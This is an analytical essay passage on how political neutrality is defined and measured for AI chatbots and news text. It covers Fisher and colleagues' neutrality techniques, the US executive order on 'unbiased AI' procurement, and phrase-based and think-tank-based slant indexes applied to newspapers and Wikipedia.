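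A model that used public opinion as its baseline, instead of an institution, would still take sides. Many studies compare a model's answers with the zero point of a political test or with the spread of answers in a survey, but Stray points out that the researchers do not argue that either is neutral. Suppose 70% of people in one country favour the death penalty and 30% in a neighbouring country do. A model that gives the majority's answer takes opposite sides in the two countries. A model that copies the percentages favours the death penalty in seven out of ten conversations in the first country and opposes it in the other three, so it still takes a side in every conversation.

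### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that moderation and silence both favour someone. They also note that neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility. A person who thinks some opinions deserve no hearing will not accept that presenting every side politely makes a chatbot neutral.

Nobody could confirm that a system was fully neutral. An examiner would have to know how an answer will affect what people believe and do, if neutrality concerns consequences, or what the developer intended, if it concerns intentions. Models also generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a model could be neutral on average while giving every user a slanted answer.

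Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it "can be a matter of degree". But if no neutral point exists, it is unclear what a more neutral system is closer to. They measure closeness by fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. This measure requires a list of those viewpoints, though not a midpoint between them.

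People who hold this view do not think more neutrality is always better. Many users prefer a model that shares their opinions, and in the United States the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. They also accept that the quality of information may differ between political camps, in which case a model that treated the camps alike might have to repeat more false claims. People who defend expert consensus as a baseline make a similar point.

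### Eight ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Some apply to a single answer, some to one system's behaviour across many answers, and one to the whole ecosystem of AI systems people use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, even if they need to know their rights |
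| Output | Avoidance | The model offers related information without answering | Users may be confused, or take a bare fact as an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as biased | The biased content can still do harm |
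| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users, and comparable topics, alike | Answers ignore a user's circumstances |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | A known bias can still sway users |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers confuse people, and unsafe systems may spread |

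Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Under uniform neutrality, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get much the same answer, while under reflective neutrality each gets an answer that suits their politics. The same model can therefore be neutral by one definition and biased by the other. A model can also be biased overall even if each answer is neutral on its own. For example, refusing to criticise a politician takes no side, but a model favours one party if it refuses to criticise only that party's politicians.

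Fisher and colleagues define neutrality through diversity as a variance among the models' answers that exceeds some threshold, *k*. Models can meet this definition and still share a slant. Three models at −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1 all lean left, but they have the same variance as three at −0.4, 0 and +0.4. Variety therefore does not guarantee that people will find both sides, and someone still has to choose *k*.

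The researchers also tested models current in early 2025. When they asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99% of cases, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in 21%. For another test, they wrote questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They saw little real debate about these questions, so they decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 8% of the time and usually presented several views.

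By the researchers' standard, Claude was too cautious. But the declaration includes a right to medical care, and Stray's study treats whether the US government should ensure everyone has health coverage as one of the country's most divisive issues. Someone who agrees with Stray that the issue is divisive could call Claude's answers the more neutral ones.

### The American order on ideological neutrality

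The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling it language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking.* Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
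- *Ideological neutrality.* Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

The order covers government purchases, not the private market. The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

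Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The "free pass" criticism is a little too strong, since under the guidance agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The criticism of self-evaluation is harder to answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, which Jillian Fisher co-wrote, compares a developer that tests its own model with a company that audits its own accounts.

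Agencies have since treated the principles differently. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on including them in all new orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, retreated from them. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the GSA's June draft of a contract clause. The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

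The GSA clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026, although the agency has not yet put it through formal rulemaking. The next day, the Pentagon told its buyers to comply with the order and the budget office's guidance, and gave them contract templates they can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order remains in force, but what a vendor must promise depends on which agency is buying.

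Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance sets a baseline or names a reference text, a compulsory test or a panel of judges. The order's examples of bias all concern DEI and include answers that incorporate the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. As written, the rule would also forbid conservative dogma, and the budget office left out DEI when it restated the principle. Still, vendors can learn from the order which answers the government objects to, but not which answers would count as neutral.

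Applying the truth-seeking principle still relies on institutions. An official checking a model's answers on history or science has to compare them with something, which in practice will usually be published scholarship or reporting. Sanger's question about who decides which sources are reliable applies here as much as to Wikipedia.

The ban on intentional bias leaves another gap, because a developer whose model picked up a lean from newspapers in its training text may not have intended it. An agency could still argue that such a model is not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, but would need a baseline to show that.

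In practice, vendors and officials choose the baseline. One vendor might compare a model's answers to matched left-wing and right-wing prompts, another might compare its own model's answers with opinion polls, and both could report success with very different models. Under the GSA clause, the government may also run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the final wording leaves some room for political misuse, but less than the earlier drafts did.

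### Who chooses the issues, the sides and the judges

The main objection to defining neutrality without an institution is that someone still has to choose which issues to test, which sides count and who judges the answers, and these choices can determine the result.

Stray's study, which looks for the answers that opposing sides approve of most and about equally, shows how much such choices matter. The researchers picked 20 issues by hand and used one survey question per issue to divide people into sides. For gun control, they considered asking whether people favour stricter gun laws, but chose to ask whether the government should impose stricter measures or protect broad gun rights. A gun owner who wants background checks but cares more about gun rights might be on different sides under the two questions. If enough people switched sides, the answers that both sides approve of would change.

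Stray accepts that who counts as a side "may itself be contested", and compares the problem to Wikipedia editors' decisions about which views are fringe. Stray proposes taking both the issues and the sides from data. Researchers could find divisive issues in surveys or legislators' votes, then group people by their opinions. If *k* positions are to represent *n* people, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people is guaranteed fair representation. Among 1,000 people, a group needs at least 250 members if there are four positions, or 100 if there are ten.

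This method includes a view based on how many people hold it, whereas Wikipedia does so based on the view's prominence in reliable sources. The two rules give different results for a belief held by a quarter of the public but almost no scholars. Someone still has to choose the population, the value of *k* and a way to measure how similar two opinions are. But those choices are easier to state and vary than a judgment about which ideas are respectable, and other researchers can check whether different choices change the result.

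Stray recognises that counting people is a poor way to settle facts, and the study covers only questions of value. Stray expects people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy even on factual disputes. This hypothesis fails if both sides believe the same false claim.

The choice of judges is just as difficult. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* relies on experts with varied backgrounds, refers their deeper disagreements to a larger group and, if that group cannot agree, takes a majority vote. On a test of neutrality, the experts' agreement scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This suggests that experts can apply the standards fairly consistently, but experts who all leaned the same way could agree just as often. Many of the method's raters are scholars or experienced journalists,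 so it still uses academia and the press as judges. The standards in *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, similarly draw on norms from journalism, government and political institutions.

Fisher and colleagues face the same problem with their proposal for a "political nutrition label", which would list a model's leanings. They call the choice of who sets the criteria "itself a political decision". A government could make labels compulsory, but the ruling party might use them to reward models that favour it. Independent civil society groups would be less open to such pressure, but they have little money and usually cannot force companies to take part.

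Stray's reply is to let people on both sides of an issue judge the answers, so that no judge has to be neutral. This is an advantage over a single panel of experts, because the people an answer is slanted against also get to judge it. Someone still has to choose the issues and sides, so the method reduces the need to trust an institution but does not eliminate it.

### The questions that divide the three views

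The disagreement between critics of these institutions, their defenders and those who want a separate definition of neutrality comes down to five questions:

1. *How slanted are the institutions' texts?* If Wikipedia and the main newspapers turn out to be close to the centre on several different measures, the critics lose much of their case. If they are far from it, defenders have to show that the distance reflects accuracy.
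2. *Do members' politics show in what they publish?* Their politics could affect how they treat a subject or which subjects they choose.
3. *Do language models inherit the slant?* If they do not, copying is a less likely explanation for a model's agreement with Wikipedia.
4. *Does a corrected source do better?* Critics would have a replacement for Wikipedia if an encyclopedia written to remove its bias proved more neutral by a standard that both sides accept. If it only leaned in another direction, the case for defining neutrality without any institution would be stronger.
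5. *Which baseline suits which purpose?* A doctor checking answers about vaccines needs the best medical evidence, whereas a teacher preparing a class debate on abortion needs a fair statement of both sides. The answer depends partly on what people want from a model, so measurements of slant cannot settle it alone.

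## How partisan slant in text is measured, and what it shows about newspapers

One common way to measure the slant of American news outlets, which Puglisi and Snyder (2015) describe in *The Balanced US Press*, is to compare their language with that of politicians. Researchers classify an outlet as Republican-leaning or Democratic-leaning according to which party's members of Congress use language more like its own. One of the two best-known studies of this kind counts politically charged phrases, and the other counts citations of think tanks.

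### From speeches in Congress to a newspaper's score

American politicians have two names for the federal tax on the property of people who have died. Most Democrats say "estate tax", while conservative opponents of the tax coined "death tax", which sounds as if it hits everyone and not just the wealthy. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used such differences to score 433 daily newspapers, which together had 74% of the country's daily circulation. They proceeded in five steps:

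1. *Count the phrases.* They took the 2005 Congressional Record, the official record of debates, removed very common words such as "the", cut the other words down to their roots, and counted each speaker's two-word and three-word phrases.
2. *Drop the useless ones.* They removed phrases that newspapers almost never print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and phrases that are too common to reveal anything, such as "third quarter".
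3. *Keep the most partisan.* They ranked the rest by a chi-squared statistic, which is high when the parties' use of a phrase differs by more than chance would explain, and kept the top 500 of each length. Ranking by a simple ratio would have favoured phrases that one party used once and the other never.
4. *Relate each phrase to ideology.* They measured a member's ideology, *y*, by George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in 2004. For each phrase they then fitted a straight line, *a* + *by*, that predicts how much a member uses the phrase from the member's *y*.
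5. *Place the newspaper.* They counted the phrases in each newspaper's 2005 coverage, leaving out opinion articles where they could, and found the value of *y* that best fits the counts.

"Use" here means a phrase's share of all the times a speaker or newspaper uses any of the 1,000 phrases. If *f* is a phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's score is

ŷ = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) / Σ *b*²

where each sum runs over all 1,000 phrases. The slope *b* is positive for a phrase that Republicans favour and negative for one that Democrats favour. A phrase that members of all leanings use equally has a slope of zero and adds nothing. Dividing by the sum of the squared slopes puts the result back on the scale of vote shares. A newspaper with a score of 0.47 therefore uses the phrases much as a member would whose constituency gave Bush 47% of the vote.

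### A worked example with two phrases

In 2005 Republicans in Congress used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. If these were the only two phrases counted, "death tax" would have a share of 0.888 among Republicans (365 out of 411) and 0.152 among Democrats (35 out of 230). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that every Republican's constituency gave Bush 60% of the vote and every Democrat's gave him 40%.

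The slope for "death tax" is then (0.888 − 0.152) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 3.68, and the intercept *a* is 0.152 − 3.68 × 0.4 = −1.32. The intercept can be negative because it describes an imaginary constituency with no Bush voters. "Estate tax" makes up the rest of the uses, so its slope is −3.68 and its intercept is 2.32.

*The Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so its shares are 0.068 for "death tax" and 0.932 for "estate tax". Its score is

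[3.68 × (0.068 + 1.32) − 3.68 × (0.932 − 2.32)] / (2 × 3.68²) = 0.38

*The Washington Times*, which has a conservative reputation, used "estate tax" only 1.3 times as often as "death tax". The shares are 0.565 for "estate tax" and 0.435 for "death tax", which give the paper a score of 0.48. The example puts the two papers in the order most readers would expect, but it also puts the *Times* slightly closer to the Democrats, at 0.4, than to the Republicans, at 0.6. One pair of phrases is therefore weak evidence of a newspaper's slant.

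### Why a text with no code phrases scores 0.49

A text that contains none of the 1,000 phrases has no shares to put into the formula. If every share is counted as zero, the formula reduces to −Σ *ab* / Σ *b*², which depends only on the intercepts and slopes from 2005 congressional speeches. With the full list of phrases, this comes to 0.49, the figure Greenstein and Zhu reported when they applied the method to Wikipedia. Any text without the phrases would get this score, whether it was a recipe or a one-sided political essay.

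The two-phrase example also gives 0.49, but only by coincidence, because the result depends on the invented vote shares. A text that used "death tax" and "estate tax" equally often would necessarily get the same score, because a speaker's shares always add up to one. The slopes of all the phrases therefore add up to zero, and adding the same amount to every share leaves the score unchanged. An article that uses both parties' vocabulary equally thus gets the same score as one that never discusses politics, so a score of 0.49 is compatible with balance but does not prove it.

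This problem seldom affects newspapers. The average paper in the sample used the phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005, and even the smallest quarter of papers averaged more than 4,000. The problem is more serious for short texts such as encyclopedia articles and chatbot answers, which may contain one code phrase or none.

### What the index picks up besides slant

Gentzkow and Shapiro checked the method by scoring members of Congress, whose ideology they already knew. The scores had a correlation of 0.61 with that ideology, which means it accounted for 37% of the variation in them. If newspapers are as hard to score as politicians, the other 63% of the variation in newspapers' scores is noise. The newspapers' scores also correlated moderately (0.40) with ratings that readers had submitted to a media directory. The index is therefore weak evidence about any single newspaper, though it can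 support conclusions about hundreds of them taken together.

Some of the error arises because the score mixes wording with subject matter. "Rosa Parks" was among the most Democratic phrases of 2005, and "Grand Ole Opry", a country music show, was among the most Republican. Both are ordinary names, not loaded terms. For their comparison of Wikipedia with *Britannica*, Greenstein and Zhu asked a copy editor to look for alternatives to each of the 1,000 phrases, and the editor found them for only 638. A newspaper can thus get a Republican score by calling the estate tax a "death tax" or by running many stories about illegal immigration. Critics of the press may well count the choice of stories as slant too, but it is a different kind, and the score does not separate the two.

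The measure failed badly for the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper. Its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often printed the phrase "African American", which in Congress strongly suggests a liberal speaker. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out.

Quotations also complicate the measure. A reporter who accurately quotes a Republican senator on the "death tax" moves the newspaper's measured slant to the right. When the researchers checked seven of the phrases by hand, about 10% of all uses were inside quotation marks, but for "death tax" the figure was 36%. The check also found that about half of the articles with "death tax" were opinion pieces that the search had failed to filter out.

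The list of phrases also goes out of date. "Private accounts" and "personal accounts" were rival names for a proposal in that year's argument over Social Security, the public pension system. Scoring a newspaper or a chatbot today requires a new list from a recent Congress, and texts that contain none of the listed phrases will get a different score under the new list.

### Readers, owners and profit

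Gentzkow and Shapiro built the index to find out why newspapers differ. For this part of the study, they excluded four papers with no clear local market, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and compared the scores of the other 429 with local voting. Where Bush's share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher, the local paper's score was about 0.015 further to the right. Within states, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in scores, while the identity of the owner explained only 4%, which could be due to chance. Most of the variation is probably noise, so 22% is a large share of the variation that could be explained.

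Newspapers might also shape their readers' politics. To rule this out as the main explanation, the researchers re-estimated the effect of readers on slant using church attendance, which predicts how a place votes but is unlikely to change in response to a newspaper's slant. The estimate stayed about the same.

Newspapers with the same owner resembled each other in slant, with a correlation of 0.29. But owners tend to buy papers in the same region, and once the researchers allowed for the state and the local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either. An owner may still influence particular stories. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study by Gilens and Hertzman that found newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it.

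Newspapers may match their readers' politics for commercial reasons. Using circulation figures by postal district for 290 papers, the researchers found that right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican districts. They estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation from its most profitable slant, although the margin of error is wide.

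These 290 newspapers had an average score of 0.473, and an average of 0.460 would have earned them the most money. They were therefore, if anything, slightly to the right of where profit alone would have put them. Their average was below the 0.49 that a text with none of the index's phrases would score, but by less than half a standard deviation. Gentzkow and Shapiro do not say whether 0.473 is left of centre, because they designed the index to compare newspapers with one another, not with "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

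These results make it harder to treat "the press" as one baseline. If local papers match the politics of their readers, a chatbot will look further left when compared with a paper from a Republican city than with one from a Democratic city. The results on readers and owners leave out *The New York Times*, the paper that critics of the media mention most.

### Placing news outlets by the think tanks they cite

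Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, focused on large national outlets and defined a political centre. They started with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group that scores members of Congress by their votes. In their adjusted version, low scores are conservative and high scores are liberal. They then counted how often members cited 200 think tanks and policy groups in speeches between 1993 and 2002, and how often 20 news outlets cited the same groups.

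Suppose there were only two think tanks and a newspaper cited the first twice as often as the second. If members of Congress with a score of 70 cited them in the same ratio, the newspaper would get a score of 70. In the full model, the chance of a member with score *x* citing a group is proportional to exp(*a* + *bx*), where *b* is higher for groups that appeal more to liberals and *a* covers any other appeal, such as a reputation for careful research. Groseclose and Milyo chose the score that best fitted each outlet's citations. They left out editorials and any citation in which the journalist or politician criticised the group or gave it a label such as "conservative".

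| Outlet or group | Score (higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|
| Average Republican in Congress | 16.1 |
| *The Washington Times* | 35.4 |
| Fox News, *Special Report* | 39.7 |
| Groseclose and Milyo's centre | 50.1 |
| *NewsHour* (public television) | 55.8 |
| *USA Today* | 63.4 |
| *The New York Times* | 73.7 |
| Average Democrat in Congress | 84.3 |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, news pages only | 85.1 |

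Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored left of the centre. Their average, 62.6, is a little over a third of the way from the centre to the average Democrat in Congress. These results are the most direct support in the older research for the claim that the national press leans left.

The result depends on the assumption that reporters and politicians choose whom to cite for the same reasons, which Nyhan (2012) disputes in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* Reporters may want a specialist where a politician would usually want an ally. If more of the recognised specialists work for groups on the left, reporters will cite those groups more often than Congress does, even if they don't favour the groups' politics. Reporters may also quote the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, in a story about racism without looking for an opposing group. A group's efforts to promote itself can also distort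 the comparison. The conservative Heritage Foundation works hard to influence legislators, and the more they cite it, the more liberal the press will look by comparison.

Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the point about specialists. They wrote that such differences could bias the result in either direction, and that the result hardly changed when they allowed for signs of a group's quality, such as having staff with the title of "researcher" or "economist". Nyhan doubts that these signs measure expertise, because they put the Family Research Council, a conservative campaign group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation, a large research institute.

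Nyhan also objects to the periods the study covers. It draws on ten years of speeches but only ten months of *The New York Times* and four months of *The Wall Street Journal*. Much of that newspaper coverage followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. A report on the treatment of prisoners might have quoted a Bush administration official on one side and Amnesty International on the other. A reader would call that balanced, but it would have moved the newspaper's measured position to the left because only Amnesty was on the study's list of groups. Nyhan cites work by John Gasper, who found that the outlets' positions were not stable over time.

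A single politician could also affect the scores. Slightly more than an eighth of the citations of the American Civil Liberties Union in Congress came from one Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, who agreed with it about campaign finance. His citations helped give the group, which most Americans consider liberal, an average score of 49.8, just to the right of the study's centre. Without them, its score would have been 55.9. Because of this, Groseclose and Milyo repeated their analysis without the group.

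Agreement between the think-tank scores and the phrase scores would make both more credible, and Groseclose later argued that they do agree. But only six outlets appear in both studies, and Nyhan found a correlation of just 0.36 across them. The correlation rises to 0.94 without *The Wall Street Journal*, which Groseclose suspected the phrase method had scored wrongly. Leaving out *The Washington Times* instead makes it −0.90. Because removing one newspaper can reverse the result, the comparison is very weak evidence of whether the scores agree.

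### Reading the news itself

Researchers can also judge what articles report and how. Groseclose and Milyo describe a 2004 study by John Lott and Kevin Hassett, who classified newspaper headlines about economic statistics as positive or negative. When the economy grows quickly, for example, one paper may report the growth and another may write that it was less than expected. They controlled for the official figures and compared headlines under Republican and Democratic presidents. Nine of the ten major newspapers they studied were more likely to print a negative headline when the president was a Republican.

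This design has the advantage of not needing a political midpoint. If the economy did better under one president, a fair newspaper should print more good news about it, and a rule requiring equal numbers of positive and negative headlines would be unfair to that president. But the design works only for subjects with an official figure to compare the headlines with, so it cannot show whether coverage of abortion, for example, is slanted. It also assumes that the official figures capture everything about the economy that a headline writer could reasonably consider.

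Language models can now rate whole articles in large numbers. In the study of AI browsers by Xia and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated about five articles as hostile to Republicans for every one it rated as favourable. These ratings are far more recent than the phrase and think-tank studies, whose data are about twenty years old. They do not measure the slant of the American press as a whole, because the researchers chose a balanced set of outlets regardless of readership. Hostile articles may also reflect a party's conduct or the scrutiny that any governing party attracts. To separate slant from scrutiny, researchers would have to compare coverage of both parties in and out of power, as Lott and Hassett did with presidents.

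GPT-5.2's ratings may reflect the model's own standard of neutrality, as may the model ratings of Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Anyone who used GPT-5.2's ratings to pick a neutral newspaper, and then judged a chatbot against that newspaper, would partly be judging one model by another model's ratings.

### Whether Congress can serve as the centre

| Method | What it measures | Where its centre comes from |
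|---|---|---|
| Phrases (Gentzkow and Shapiro) | Wording and choice of subject | The researchers claim no neutral point; the scale comes from votes for Bush in 2004 |
| Think tanks (Groseclose and Milyo) | Choice of outside experts and groups | The average voting score in Congress |
| Headlines (Lott and Hassett) | Tone of economic news | Official figures, with equal treatment of both parties' presidents |
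| Ratings by a language model (Xia and colleagues) | Whole articles | The model's own judgment of neutrality |

Congress has advantages as a centre. Voters elect it, its votes and speeches are public, and its two parties supply the sides in most American political disputes. Groseclose and Milyo also corrected for some of the ways it misrepresents voters. They gave senators from large states more weight, added imaginary liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members, and used averages because House district boundaries slightly favoured Republicans. The corrected averages for 1995 to 1999 were 49.9 in the Senate and 50.2 in the House, which gave them their centre of 50.1.

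The average ADA score fell in a gap between two distant groups of politicians. In 1999, only three of the 100 senators scored between 33 and 67. Groseclose and Milyo avoided the median, the score of the middle member, because it is unstable when so few members are moderate. In their own data, the median over the same five years was 40.6 in the House and 58.2 in the Senate. *Special Report* on Fox News was almost exactly at the House median, while *NewsHour*, ABC's *Good Morning America* and CNN's *NewsNight* were to the right of the Senate median. Most of the 20 outlets were to the left of both medians, so the choice of median matters mainly for outlets near the middle.

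The centre also depends on the period used. When Groseclose and Milyo used the more liberal Congresses of 1975 to 1994, it moved to 54.0. The same 18 outlets remained to its left, but *Special Report* fell from the fifth most centrist outlet to the fifteenth. Nyhan calls the political centre "a moving target" because it can shift with every major election. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge that, by world standards, nearly all the American outlets they studied might be right of centre.

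Members of Congress are also an odd choice as a neutral group. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* (Gross, Shalizi and Gelman, 2011), a response to Groseclose's later book, notes that he treats the media as the only possible source of bias. Legislators and advocacy groups may also be unrepresentative, for instance because candidates need large donations to run for office. If so, part of the distance between a newspaper and Congress could come from the slant of Congress.

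The most fundamental objection is that a text can be far from the average legislator because it is right. Gelman (2007) was otherwise impressed by the think-tank study, but wrote in *measuring media* that "bias" was not quite the right word, since it implies a departure from some unbiased position or truth. Groseclose and Milyo agree that their measure has nothing to do with accuracy, and suggest "slant" for readers who dislike their use of "bias". In their hypothetical example, most of the relevant facts favour free trade, but liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced it is harmful and mostly mention its drawbacks. By their definition, an unbiased journalist would have to emphasise the drawbacks too.

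Congress is therefore a defensible yardstick for judging which party's politicians a text resembles, and for comparing texts on that basis. To conclude that a newspaper or a chatbot is unfair, one also has to argue that a fair text would sound like the average member of Congress. Groseclose and Milyo do not make that argument. They describe reporting a representative selection of the facts as "an ideal that a journalist perhaps should pursue before our notion", and they use Congress partly because nobody can list all the facts relevant to a story.

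## Greenstein and Zhu's studies of Wikipedia

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu took the 1,000 phrases that Gentzkow and Shapiro had drawn from speeches in Congress and counted them in Wikipedia. In four studies, one of them with Yuan Gu, they measured how far its articles on American politics leaned, whether editors corrected the lean, and how the articles compared with *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They found that the articles leaned towards the Democrats, but only slightly by 2011. The size of the remaining lean depends on how one treats articles with none of the phrases and on whether one counts by article or by word.

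### How Wikipedia leaned in 2011

For their 2012 study, Greenstein and Zhu took a copy of English Wikipedia from 16 January 2011 and selected every article that contained "republican" or "democrat". They then removed articles about other countries' politics, which cut the number from 111,216 to 70,668. The sample ranged from articles on George Bush and the Iraq War to biographies of city mayors.

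Greenstein and Zhu scored each article with Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula and gave a zero to articles without code phrases. They capped the values of the nine most partisan phrases on each side because phrases such as "civil rights" and "illegal immigration" had such extreme values that they could have distorted all the results.

Only 28,382 of the articles (40.2%) contained a code phrase. Their average slant was −0.09, on the Democratic side, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Zero corresponds to 0.49 on the original scale, so the average article used the phrases roughly like a member of Congress whose constituency gave Bush 40% of the vote. The 290 newspapers for which Gentzkow and Shapiro had sales figures averaged about −0.02 on the same scale. Wikipedia was probably to the left of the typical local paper, though the comparison is loose because a newspaper's score rests on thousands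 of phrases, while most of these articles had ten or fewer.

Slant varied by topic. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16 and articles on government −0.14, while articles on trade averaged +0.06. Foreign policy, war and abortion were all within 0.02 of zero. Some of this variation comes from the phrase list. "Civil rights" is itself one of the most Democratic phrases, so an article on the subject will almost always score as Democratic. Some of the most disputed topics also had very few articles with a code phrase: 71 on abortion, 56 on gun control and five on Social Security.

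Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia's political articles leaned Democratic on average, even though most of those with a measurable slant leaned Republican. They sorted articles by the slant of their first and latest versions. Among the latest versions, about 17,900 leaned Republican and 10,500 leaned Democratic. The average was still Democratic because the articles on that side tended to be further from zero. About 4,600 articles were more than one standard deviation to the left, compared with 2,800 that far to the right.

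### Articles with no code phrases

The other 42,286 articles contained no code phrases. In 2012 Greenstein and Zhu mostly treated the slant of these articles as unmeasurable and left them out of the average, so the −0.09 covers two-fifths of the sample. If every article without a phrase counted as zero, the average would be about −0.04.

Greenstein and Zhu later changed how they classified articles without code phrases. In an interview published in December 2012, Greenstein said that follow-up work suggested these articles were probably neutral. Greenstein and colleagues explain that the follow-up found no evidence that their underlying traits differed from those of articles in which Democratic and Republican phrases cancelled out. The later studies therefore count both kinds as unslanted.

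That is a reasonable working assumption, but it does not show that the articles were fair, because a one-sided text can avoid every code phrase.

Articles with only one or two code phrases are another difficulty. The formula uses shares, so an article's slant is in effect an average over its code phrases. An article that uses "death tax" once, and no other code phrase, gets the same score as one that uses it 50 times. Because of this averaging, scores in the later studies never go beyond about −0.61 and +0.62, however many phrases an article has.

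With so few phrases, chance can look like bias. A writer might be equally likely to use a Democratic phrase worth −0.2 or a Republican phrase worth +0.2. Greenstein and Zhu measure bias as distance from zero, so an article with one phrase always has a bias of 0.2. With two phrases, the average bias falls to 0.1, because they cancel out half the time. With four, it is 0.075. The measured bias shrinks as phrases accumulate, even though the writer is equally balanced throughout.

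### Why the average moved towards zero

Greenstein and Zhu tracked Wikipedia's slant over time by taking up to ten versions of each article, spread across its history. About 238,000 of these 647,000 versions contained a code phrase. The table gives the average slant of those 238,000 versions by year, next to the average for articles that first appeared that year, measured while they were less than a year old.

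| Year | All versions from that year | New articles in their first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 2003 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| 2004 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| 2005 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 2006 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| 2007 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 2008 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2009 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 2010 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Greenstein and Zhu concluded that new articles changed Wikipedia's average slant more than revision did. Tens of thousands of nearly centred articles joined a small, heavily Democratic early group. The articles from 2002 still averaged −0.29 in their ninth year, and those from later years barely moved as they aged. Revision almost never reversed an article's slant, and only 27 articles went from one extreme to the other.

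The paper's figures don't fully support two of its statements. Greenstein and Zhu write that the later articles had "an opposite point of view" from the earlier ones, but every year's new articles from 2002 onwards leaned Democratic on average, though only slightly after 2003. They also write that most articles "arrive with a slant", but only about a fifth of first versions contained a code phrase. More than half of the articles with a measurable slant in 2011 had acquired their first code phrase through later editing. Those articles ended up leaning Republican more than twice as often as Democratic, so revision affected Wikipedia's slant, mainly by adding code phrases to articles that had started without any.

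The 2002 figure of −0.53 is close to the lowest score an article can get. Greenstein suggested that college students, who had fast connections on campus, were overrepresented among early contributors, or that a group of opinionated Democrats happened to arrive first. Many of the articles may also have shared a strongly Democratic phrase, such as "African American", which distorted the score of the *Chicago Defender*. For example, a batch of town profiles that each gave the African American share of the population would score as extremely Democratic without any partisan intent. The sample has more than three times as many measurable versions from 2002 as from 2003, which would fit a batch of similar articles. Listing the phrases in the 2002 articles would show which explanation is right.

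If the early score came from census-style wording, much of the apparent correction did too, which weakens the study as evidence that Wikipedia began on the left and corrected itself. The average for new articles since 2004, about −0.04, is a safer guide to how contributors were writing.

### Whether more contributors make an article more neutral

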